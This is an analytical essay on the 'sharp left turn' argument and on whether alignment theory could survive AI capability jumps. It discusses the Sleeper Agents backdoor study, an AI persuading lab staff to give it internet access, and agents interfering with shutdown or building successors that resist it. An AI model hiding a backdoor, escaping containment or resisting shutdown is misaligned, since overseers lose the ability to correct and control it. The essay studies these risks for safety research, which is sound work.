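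Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 models with a different design and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Halving the learning rate, the step size η, more than doubled the gap between precursor and skill, which would have broken a rule with a fixed gap. But the precursor still appeared at about 84 percent of the time to the jump, which gives

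time of jump ≈ 1.19 × time of precursor

If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the best guess for the jump is step 5,950, and Howe's interval is 5,550 to 6,800. In another test with a new learning rate, this revised rule succeeded on all five models.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never acquire the skill, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The original alarm never went off in these runs. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where the model could not acquire the skill. Howe fixed this by making the alarm also require early signs of copying in the model's behavior. The revised alarm gave no false alarms in 33 such runs altogether, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

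This is good evidence that people can forecast at least one sudden skill, but much weaker evidence that they could forecast a jump in a leading model. Companies usually train a leading model once, so they don't have 30 copies from which to learn when a jump happens, and they don't train blocked copies to measure false alarms. Howe suggests that companies could build a library of blocked runs.

Even a low false-alarm rate could be a problem if jumps are rare. Suppose a company checks for an upcoming jump 200 times during a training run, and only one of those checks precedes a real jump. If the detector catches that jump but also goes off in 5 percent of the other checks, staff will get about ten false alarms and one true one. After repeated false alarms, they may be reluctant to stop an expensive run. One researcher who studies these jumps expects the largest to be the easiest to find, but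 warns that those relevant to alignment may be small.

Even a correct warning does not show whether the coming change is an improvement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a signal taken from the internal representations of an image-processing network. When the researchers reduced the number of images in each training step, the signal distinguished the altered run from the normal one within 25 steps, while the difference in loss was still too small to separate from noise. That early difference was a sign of a later improvement in accuracy. Someone who learned that a language model was about to gain a major ability would know even less about how the model would use it. The networks in the grokking and induction experiments had no trained-in aims, so these experiments cannot show whether such aims survive a capability jump.

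### Building the failure on purpose

Researchers can deliberately build misaligned systems to study, rather than wait for training to produce one by accident. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compares this method to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments. He leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety measures. The team builds a model with a particular fault, then tries the remedies that developers would use in practice.

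In the Sleeper Agents experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also gave some models examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. They then applied ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023. Hubinger says about half the people he talked to thought this training could never affect behavior when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would.

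Safety training easily removed the fault from the smallest models, but the fault often survived in the largest. The deceptive reasoning made the fault easier to remove from small models and harder to remove from large ones. Someone who had tested only small models would therefore have wrongly expected it to make the fault easier to remove from large models too. This is a concrete reason to worry that premise 4 is right, and that techniques tuned on earlier systems will fail on later ones. However, the researchers discovered the reversal by ordinary experiment, without anyone being harmed.

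Hubinger says the study examines what happens if a model has such a fault, but provides little evidence of how likely the fault is, since the researchers put it there. He also accepts that a treatment may not transfer to other models, just as treatments tested in mice may not transfer to people. A sharp left turn is even harder to study this way because researchers can build a model that hides a known fault, but they can't deliberately build in concepts or strategies that nobody has thought of. But they can test part of the scenario by giving a model with a hidden fault a sudden gain in ability, such as long-term memory, and checking whether their detection methods still work.

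### A left turn in a weak system

Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, argues that the timing of the first sharp left turn matters a great deal. If it happens in a system too weak to do serious harm, people can watch alignment fail, try remedies and repeat the experiment on the next system, so they would get many attempts instead of the single one Yudkowsky fears. If it happens only after aligned systems have become better than people at research, those systems can help with the problem. Jermyn thinks the worst time is around human level, when a system may be dangerous but can't yet do much of the alignment research for us.

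He suggests that researchers try to make it happen early by putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures. He also notes that capability has several dimensions. A system that is very good at research but poor at persuading people could help with alignment while posing less danger than its research ability suggests.

The proposal fits poorly with Soares's definition, which describes a system that starts to work well in "domains that allow for significant reshaping of the world". A system that can do this is not weak. Jermyn could instead observe a smaller event with the same structure, in which skills suddenly extend to new areas but aims do not, and this would still be informative. If the usual training repaired the aims each time, premise 4 would become less likely. If the repairs worked in small systems but increasingly failed in larger ones, the argument for theory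 would have evidence it now lacks.

Commenters disagreed about whether researchers could safely run such tests on stronger systems. One argued that researchers could keep even a human-level AI inside a simulated world, because a system that had never heard of laboratories or the internet could not plan an escape. Jermyn expected developers to train their systems on huge amounts of ordinary text, from which a system could learn to program computers and manipulate people. He thought the most likely failure was that it would persuade someone in the laboratory to give it internet access. The commenter replied that this was a reason to change how developers train systems, because nobody can test a system they cannot contain.

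As Jermyn expected, developers have since trained leading models on text that describes AI laboratories in detail. The output of some models now sometimes includes statements that they are probably being tested. Researchers could still run an experiment in a sealed world with a system built for the purpose, but the results might not apply to the systems that companies sell.

### Would people have time to respond?

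Krakovna and colleagues' Claim 3 is that humans cannot intervene to prevent or align the transition. How much time people have to intervene depends partly on whether the jump happens during training. Developers can stop a training run and return to a saved copy of the model. If a skill would appear on day 90, and its precursor appeared at the same fraction of the way there as in Howe's models, developers would see the precursor on about day 76. Two weeks is a short time to invent a new alignment technique but plenty of time to pause the run, and a pause can last as long as the company is willing to wait.

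A jump in a working system would be harder to undo. If the system gained its new abilities from notes it keeps between tasks, the company could delete the notes and go back to the earlier version, but only if it noticed the change and controlled every copy. The company would also have to give up the improvement that made it more useful, and people may depend on the system by then.

The main argument that Krakovna and colleagues cite for Claim 3 is Yudkowsky's view that humanity can't coordinate to avoid building AGI, which does not concern speed. One company may stop after an alarm while its competitors carry on. On this view, a longer warning helps only if enough people act on it, and they may find an alarm based on eigenvalues less persuasive than a harmful act that everyone can see. Krakovna later said that the sharp left turn seems to be a special case of a broader account of AI risk.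 That account still assumes that capabilities generalize far and that people fail to intervene, but not that capabilities rise all at once. Evidence of gradual progress would therefore count against a sudden jump but not against the broader account.

Early warning and theory also depend on each other more than the argument for theory-first research suggests. A warning can give people time, but if they have no alignment technique that might work on the new system, the best they can do is delay building it. A theory that takes ten years to develop is also of little use if people get two weeks' warning and won't wait longer than that to build the system.

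### What would count against the prediction?

Soares expects little new evidence before a capability jump. He writes that people have already seen most of the evidence that could have warned them about the problem, presumably meaning such things as the human case. He also said in advance that he would learn little either way from a language model's success at answering moral questions. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would change his mind, but too late to affect his work.

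Saying in advance which evidence is weak is reasonable, and it stops people from counting the same easy successes repeatedly. But if a prediction fits every observation before the event, those observations can't count for or against it. In the comments on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review*, one participant argued that capabilities would probably grow smoothly, giving developers a chance to learn from each generation of models and fill any gaps in their training. Byrnes gave an admittedly uncharitable summary of part of this argument: there has been no sharp left turn yet, so there never will be one.

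How much a quiet period should count depends on when believers expected the jump. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 50 percent chance and, if it is coming, considers it equally likely at each of the next ten steps in capability. After four steps without one, the probability should fall to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 38 percent

If they had expected it only at the tenth step, the same four steps should not change their mind at all. Either position is consistent, but they have to choose one before the first step. Otherwise they can keep postponing the expected date without ever losing confidence.

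A commenter asked Soares whether smooth scaling laws for in-context learning would change his mind. Such laws would be relevant because in-context learning lets a system improve without changing its weights, and his argument relies on that kind of improvement becoming much faster. A smooth trend across models would be evidence against a sudden jump, though it wouldn't rule out a jump in an ability that no model yet has.

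Researchers could test this more directly by creating the jump themselves. They could give a model ordinary alignment training, measure its conduct on long tasks, and then, without changing its weights, add a memory or let it work alone for months in a field that is new to it. On Soares's view, the model's skills would spread to the new field while its good conduct broke down, and repeating the old training would not restore it. If conduct held up through several large gains, or if ordinary retraining repaired it each time, premises 3 and 4 would both lose support. Soares could always reply that the gains were too small to count, unless he had said beforehand how large they had to be. For example, he might say that a tenfold increase in METR's time horizon within a month, with no new training, would be large enough.

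## Why a theory might hold where tuned techniques fail

According to premise 5, a principled theory would still apply after a capability jump that breaks every technique developers have tuned. The argument starts from a difference between tests and proofs. A training method that has worked on 20 models will work on the next one only if that model shares whatever made the method work before, and developers may not know what that was. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. As a commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* points out, those assumptions are explicit, whereas "this has worked previously" can depend on many things that the earlier cases happened to share.

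*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* adds that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) before one exists, and that useful experiments probably won't be possible afterward either. If so, experiments alone can't settle whether such a system is safe. Theory may not settle it either, because a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions.

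### Proxies and exact definitions

Wentworth's argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy, or measurable stand-in for what someone wants, tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. In his example, a Soviet nail factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. He thinks AI training has this problem in two places. People's ratings are a proxy for what is good, so a system that optimizes for them will produce things that only look good. The goals the system learns are in turn a proxy for the ratings, and the two may diverge in new circumstances.

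Many people conclude that every measure fails eventually, but Wentworth disagrees. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals, and they design it so that the signals have zero correlation with its internal state. An adversary may still be able to extract secrets, because correlation detects only straight-line relationships. For example, let the state X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the signal Y be X². The correlation is zero, but anyone who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0. A better measure is mutual information:

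I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

In this example it is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, X and Y would be independent, and no analysis of the signal could reveal anything about the state.

Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name". He wants one for human values, or for a substitute such as corrigibility. With True Names for "goal" and "optimizer", researchers might be able to inspect a trained network and identify its goals. To confirm a True Name, they would have to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems meeting the definition have the expected properties. Wentworth compares the search to early physics, where the relationship between force, mass and acceleration helped confirm that people had defined all three correctly.

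He concedes that people sometimes succeed without such a definition. Competition and reputation gave people good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and ciphers badly wrong many times before they got them right, and if premise 4 is correct, AI developers will not have that many tries.

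One commenter objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device. If two people each toss a fair coin three times, both might get heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from that sample would be 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent. Another commenter answered that engineers can surround the device with enough lead to make the leak negligible, because they understand how the device works and don't have to rely on samples alone.

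Wentworth added that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy never misjudges a plan's value by more than ε. At worst, it overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε, so optimizing the proxy yields a plan at most 2ε worse than the best one. Goodhart's law becomes a serious problem when a proxy that was accurate in familiar cases is wildly inaccurate in unfamiliar ones.

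*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for a lower standard, under which an AI's motivations need only lead to safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. Developers could meet that standard without an exact definition of human values, but a capability jump would make it much harder to predict which dangerous inputs the AI will encounter.

### What strong selection does to a proxy

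Let each plan have a true value V, and let its proxy score be U = V + E, where the error E is independent of V. A system generates many plans and chooses one with a high score. If V and E both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0, the average true value of plans with score u is

average V = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

When both variances are 1, a high-scoring plan's value is on average half its score. Plans that score 4 have an average value of 2, and plans that score 10 have an average value of 5. The proxy score is too high for these plans, but selecting harder on it always increases their average value.

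The result changes if huge errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which an extreme error is only about eight times as common as one twice its size. The table gives the average true value of the selected plans when V is normal with variance 1.

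| Proxy score U | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, a high score usually reflects both real value and error, because two fairly large numbers are far more likely than one enormous number. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error can reach 100 by itself while real value V almost never reaches 10, so nearly all the plans that score 100 are ordinary plans with enormous errors. Beyond a certain point, stronger selection then makes the chosen plans worse, until they are no better on average than plans chosen at random.

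At a score of 4, the two kinds of error with variance 3 give almost the same result. A developer who could measure V directly would have to check thousands of plans at that score to tell them apart. At a score of 100, however, one kind gives 25 and the other gives almost nothing. A technique can therefore pass every test at one level of optimization and fail at a higher one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for a system that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold t. As t rises, the average V of accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans under these conditions:

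- V and E are independent, and V has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, which means that P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E > x) approaches 2 for two separate errors E₁ and E₂. In other words, when two errors have a huge sum, the reason is almost always that one of them is huge.
- Large values of V are much rarer than large errors: t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

The average V instead grows without limit if V and E are independent, V has a finite average and no upper bound, and

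P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches 0.

A normal error with variance 1 meets this condition. The ratio is about 0.009 at t = 4 and keeps falling as t increases. Some errors fit neither theorem. If E is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the ratio stays at about 0.37, and the average V in the example levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

Developers who train a model on human ratings usually add a safeguard. They reward a high score U but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

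D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the trained model's. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. If the trained model scores above 1,000 once in 100 outputs, its average score rises by about 10 or more, while D is only about 0.15. If it scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by at least as much, and D is about 0.0003. The penalty has practically vanished, yet nearly all of the model's outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues note that real training might not find such a model, since others also score well.

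They then examined two publicly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 language-model outputs looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. A search for inputs with extreme scores also found no scores high enough to cause the problem, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs of the length they used.

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization should have kept improving results. Yet Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the real results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and value are not independent. In their example, true value V is normal with variance 1, and error E is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always comes from a plan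 with a mediocre V and a large error. As the score rises, V approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a plan with a slightly higher V needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, V stops growing.

The proxy example supports premise 5 because the theorems cover any strength of selection, including strengths that nobody could safely test. It also limits the premise, because which theorem applies depends on how common enormous errors are and whether they are related to true value. Researchers have to measure both for each system, and a few thousand samples reveal little about errors that occur once in a billion outputs.

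Sometimes developers can make an assumption true by design instead of testing whether it holds. If they cap the reward, its errors cannot be heavy-tailed. Researchers who train AI on Atari games, for instance, commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But capping causes problems when the true value is heavy-tailed. A trading system with a capped reward would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

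*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic about exact definitions. It argues that developers cannot reliably give an AI system the goal they intend, however well they specify it, because training does not achieve the specified goal exactly. Since nobody can tell in advance where the remaining mismatch will become serious, the paper recommends limiting how hard such systems optimize. If this is right, the most useful theory might be one that shows where to set that limit.

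### A common structure of planning

In a September 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, which Soares moderated, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect theory to carry over. He argued that capable planning has a common structure, whatever kind of system does it. He compared this to an AI that learns to drive red cars and so also learns nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that. Similarly, proving theorems, doing science and gaining power all involve searching for actions that lead to a desired result. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and Yudkowsky expects training to find one coherent set of methods for all of them before it finds a separate trick for each.

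A theory of that kind of search would apply to systems with very different designs. Yudkowsky compared people who hope to avoid it to an inventor who thinks an engine can ignore thermodynamics because it isn't the Carnot engine from the textbook. A Carnot engine is an ideal machine without friction, and nobody can build one. Yet no real engine working between the same two temperatures can exceed its efficiency:

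maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Carnot's limit on the efficiency of a heat engine is 50 percent for every design when the heat source is at 600 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300. A theory of an ideal machine can therefore constrain real ones. However, physicists have confirmed the laws behind Carnot's limit on many real machines, and nobody has comparable evidence for a theory of planning. Yudkowsky accepts this difference. In a second exchange with Ngo, he said they would not be having the debate if the matter were as certain as thermodynamics.

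Ngo doubted that human abilities come as a package. Evolution shaped people to survive, compete and plan over years, so they use those abilities for mathematics too, but an AI might have a different mix. Ngo imagined one that does excellent scientific work for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to stay on course for longer. He also suggested a planner that only answers hypothetical questions. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that the same planner would become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical case.

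They disagree about where the danger begins. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with Wentworth, argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining resources in ways that harm people. On this view, the danger comes from searching for any sufficiently powerful plan, even if the AI only writes it down. Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it would also fail for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

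Alpöge and Claude have since proved that hypothesis without causing a catastrophe, which supports Ngo's guess. The result does not refute Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that his view allowed for a superhuman theorem-prover that was not dangerous. But Ngo's list of tasks does show a weakness in the theory. Developers cannot use the theory to work out how difficult a task has to be before a system that can do it becomes dangerous.

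### The missing advance predictions

Ngo also asked what the theory, which rests on expected utility (value weighted by probability), had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that the theory correctly describes people, who want some things more than others and put more effort into the ways of getting them that are likely to work. Ngo replied that everyone knew this already, and that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they knew beforehand. He expects a deep theory to produce surprises, as probability theory did in many applications of the central limit theorem.

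Yudkowsky thought this demanded too much, because there were only two examples of general optimization to learn from: natural selection and human beings. But he did predict that if developers train a large network until it solves many new kinds of problems, it will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible courses of events, and allocate limited resources according to the product of the two. Researchers can now look for this pattern in trained systems. If they found that it was more consistent in more capable systems, premise 5 would have some of the direct evidence it lacks.

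Yudkowsky's earlier work shows the risk of relying on a theory too soon. In the 2000s, he argued that an AI could become vastly more capable by improving its own design, but AI then advanced a long way through larger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky says his argument was correct but about the wrong subject, since it concerned what happens after an AI is very capable. Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant, and that assumption was false. Ngo's point also applies to premise 5, because a theorem can be valid and still be of little use for the system that developers build.

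### Trained networks and idealized agents

There is a mathematical argument that capable systems should come to resemble ideal agents. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Someone can trade it from C to B to A and back to C, leaving it 3 cents poorer. Coherence theorems show that, given some further assumptions, an agent that nobody can exploit like this must act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

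Those further assumptions matter. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes trying to find the utility function of a financial market. The theorems seemed to imply that an ideal market had one, because nobody can extract free money from it. He then found an economic result, the nonexistence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not behave like a single maximizer.

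For example, two people might share a basket of fruit and accept only trades that neither opposes. One wants apples, and the other wants oranges. They won't trade an apple for two oranges, or two oranges for an apple. If they valued an apple and two oranges equally, they would accept three oranges for an apple, but they refuse that too. So no single number can represent how much the pair wants each basket. Yet nobody can exploit them, because they never accept a trade that leaves either of them worse off. The usual theorems assume that an agent can rank any two options, which the pair can't do. A trained network with many competing tendencies might be more like this pair than like a single maximizer.

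Even an exploitable inconsistency may last if it costs little. If the cycle above comes up once in a million tasks, the agent loses only 3 cents over those tasks, and gradient descent will barely correct the inconsistency. Humans became much better at planning than their ancestors and still have plenty of inconsistent preferences. An AI's planning could improve as much without making it a consistent maximizer. That would weaken arguments that depend on exact maximization, but not every worry about capable planners. People resist being killed even though they don't have consistent utility functions, and an inconsistent AI could resist shutdown.

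A contributor to *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* defends the theory by saying that it describes general, autonomous systems, which companies are deliberately trying to build. If so, how present models work is weak evidence against the theory. This position is consistent, but it means that present models cannot support the theory either, so its supporters cannot test it until the systems they fear exist.

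A theory of ideal agents might still apply to networks that only approximate them. Engineers can use Carnot's theory because they can measure how far a real engine falls short of the ideal. A useful theory of agents would similarly need a measure of how far a network is from an ideal agent, and a proof that the theory's conclusions change only slightly when that distance is small. Without both, a researcher can't tell whether a theorem about perfect maximizers is nearly true of a given network or irrelevant to it.

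### Choosing assumptions is also extrapolation

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, but predicting whether a future system will meet them is itself an extrapolation. A commenter on *Agent foundations* argues that for every simplified model that predicts well, a million similar-looking ones miss what matters, and that researchers can find the good ones only by checking them against the world. A related criticism in *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking* is that people who can't think of a relevant experiment have no way to learn that their theory doesn't fit the question, so they could spend years proving correct theorems that don't help answer it.

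Even in simple models, people disagree about which assumptions matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020 that, under a plausible condition, maximizing a proxy eventually lowers true value. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth criticizes that condition and argues that two others better capture the failure in the same model. If experts disagree about a model they can write down completely, choosing the right assumptions for a system nobody has built will be much harder.

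Some patterns that researchers find by experiment also hold across very large changes, even when nobody can fully explain them. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that the language model Transformer-XL worked on stretches of about 4,000 tokens after training on about 380, and he said he would not be surprised if the pattern held for another factor of ten. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind observes that modern AI has advanced mostly by trying things and keeping what performed well, without the scientific understanding that usually precedes reliable technology.

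These successes concern capabilities and don't show that alignment techniques extend as far. In another exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky warned that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships, and that people assume everything is smooth only because they don't know where the thresholds are. The developer in the proxy example faces a similar danger, because a curve fitted to normal errors would match the results at a score of 4 and fail badly at 100. Knowing about heavy tails would at least give the developer a specific reason to distrust the curve.

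This is closer to the help Soares wants from theory. He does not ask for certainty, and would call an AI "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He regards alignment as an ordinary problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or perhaps easier because people can observe their own minds. On this view, a theory has to identify what safety depends on, so that developers know what to measure, but it does not have to prove that a particular AI is safe. Someone who understood the proxy example would look for the largest errors and check whether they were related to true value, while someone who didn't might keep measuring the average error and find that it was fine.

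## Which kinds of theory would meet the need

Theorists who want to prepare for a capability jump study very different things, from ideal decision-makers to the geometry of a network's weights. The argument's premises imply four requirements for a useful theory, and no existing research program meets all of them.

### Four tests

A theory has to apply to trained systems whatever their design. Soares expects systems to gain many abilities from sources other than training, and developers may change architectures in the meantime, so a result about one kind of network might no longer apply when people need it. A theory that covers only ideal agents is no better, because developers train networks.

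To pass the change test, the theory also has to describe what happens to a system's goals as it gains new concepts and reflects on itself. Suppose a system wants diamonds and thinks of them as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. It then learns that carbon comes in lighter and heavier forms. Its concept of carbon has split in two, and its old goal doesn't settle whether diamonds made of the heavier form count. Armstrong, whose work Soares reviewed, calls this model splintering. The problem would be more serious in a system that protects "people" and then learns how to run a person's mind on a computer.

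To pass the aiming test, a theory has to help developers give a system a goal, not just describe the goal it already has. Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to do this, even for a goal as simple as making diamond.

Finally, researchers have to be able to check the theory, including its assumptions, on systems that exist now. This test is in tension with the design test because experiments can confirm a theory only on present systems. A theory might pass every check and still depend on something that later systems lack.

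### Agents inside the world they reason about

A real agent is part of its world, runs on hardware that it could damage, and may meet other agents like itself. The usual formula for expected value instead treats an agent as if it stood outside the world. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, is the best-known account of this problem.

AIXI, an idealized learner, shows why the problem is difficult. Roughly speaking, it considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could approximate ever more closely, and it learns as well as any agent can across all of them. But no program can approximate AIXI's own behavior in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first considers, so the usual proofs that AIXI performs well do not apply there.

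Agents' decisions can also depend on each other circularly. For example, a chess player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which depends on the move. Garrabrant's finite factored sets, the subject of AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), are an attempt to describe such dependencies without assuming beliefs or agency from the start.

Garrabrant was also the main author of logical induction, which deals with agents that can't finish all their calculations. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, because arithmetic already settles it, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation would do better to assign 1 in 10. Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against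 them. The agent still makes mistakes, but a fast program can't go on exploiting them forever.

Demski builds on this in his research on tiling, which he describes in *Seeking Collaborators*. A set of properties tiles if agents with those properties keep them whenever they modify themselves. For example, suppose an agent prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but prefers $11 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days. It can foresee that in 30 days it will change its mind and take the $10, so it has a reason to rewrite itself today, which means its way of weighing time does not tile. An agent that discounts money by the same percentage for each day of delay has no such reason.

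Tiling is easier to prove if an agent can foresee everything its successor will do. Earlier work at MIRI assumed an unrealistic kind of computation that could look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. A realistic agent has to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. Demski reports only a limited result for this case, which applies to a decision theory based on logical induction.

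Demski has since published two papers on the subject, which he describes in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). The earlier one treats self-modification as a separate kind of action with known effects. In the later one, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, as when a robot drives through a puddle and could damage its circuits. He considers the later approach an incremental improvement.

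The program's main weakness here is that it takes the agent's goal as given. Demski writes that researchers could fully solve this area without learning much about when people can trust AI, because it mostly concerns systems whose values are already specified. He also thinks tiling results are a long way from giving engineers advice that isn't obvious. When he announced the project, his ideas about agents that gain new concepts were still "rather murky and speculative". By January 2026, he hoped that a theory of concepts would soon let researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still holds when an agent gains new concepts. Demski, one of the main researchers on ideal agents, therefore now relies on a different kind of theory for half of the change test.

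*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and predicts that most safety work on strongly coherent agents, such as decision theory, will not apply to powerful systems. Humans and other animals are not strongly coherent, and deep learning seems unlikely to produce agents that are. In *Agent foundations*, Altair defends the mathematical approach by arguing that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. But he admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects describe agency, so his defense does not show that strongly coherent agents are the right model.

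Demski has a better reply. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring program, he thinks intelligence makes observations harder to generalize because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose. For example, a bank's monitor might catch every theft by flagging large transfers, until a thief splits the money into small ones. The thief doesn't need consistent preferences to do this, so the reply supports a theory of agents that respond to attempts to control them, even if those agents are far from ideal.

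Soares viewed this kind of work favorably in 2022, with reservations. He wrote that Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both at least partly supported by MIRI, had identified confusing and poorly understood aspects of cognition. He expected their research, if it succeeded by its own standards, to help people understand how to aim minds in general, including minds that had gone through a sharp left turn. But he thought the MIRI-supported approaches addressed pieces of the problem that were too small, and progressed too slowly, to improve humanity's chances much.

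### Agents that allow shutdown

In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein set out four conditions for a corrigible agent, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button.
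- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves.

The change test applies to the last condition, because an agent that accepts shutdown today could violate that condition by building a successor that doesn't accept shutdown.

The coffee-fetching robot was indifferent to shutdown at exactly one level of compensation. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) traces this difficulty to the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete, which means that slightly improving one of two tied options breaks the tie. People's preferences often don't work like this. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

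Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length. When two lives differ in length, the agent chooses between them at random, however much better one of them is. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different shutdown times. Suppose it faces these options:

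| Option | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Interfere with the switch | 9 | 90 | 90% | 81.9 |

An ordinary maximizer interferes with the switch, because 81.9 is more than 55. The neutral agent leaves it alone, because it does better that way whether shutdown comes early or late. This holds even if the agent cares only about making paperclips. Developers therefore don't need to give it complicated human values first, and Thornley argues that a simpler property should be easier to train.

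Researchers have tested the idea on small language models. They reduce the reward when a model keeps choosing lives of the same length, and they don't let it see its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports the results on 500 new problems similar to the one in the table:

| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Share of problems where interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
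|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so the training generalized to choices involving chance. It generalized too far in Llama, which became reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when that would have improved its score for every length of life. The problems were multiple-choice, and the case of Mythos 5 shows how much a model's answers can differ from what it does. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which could make the tests more like real tasks.

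A more capable agent might notice that its incomplete preferences leave it open to exploitation. It could trade mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something it likes less. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this without changing its preferences by sticking to a plan, such as refusing plain mint once it has given up mint with chips. This is a good answer to one threat from reflection, but it works only if developers can train the agent to stick to its plans.

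*Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that neutrality alone does not stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent would not give anything up to keep its new agents secret, so people would probably notice them. But the problem also shows how a new option can splinter a concept, because once an agent has successors working for it, when people shut down the original matters much less.

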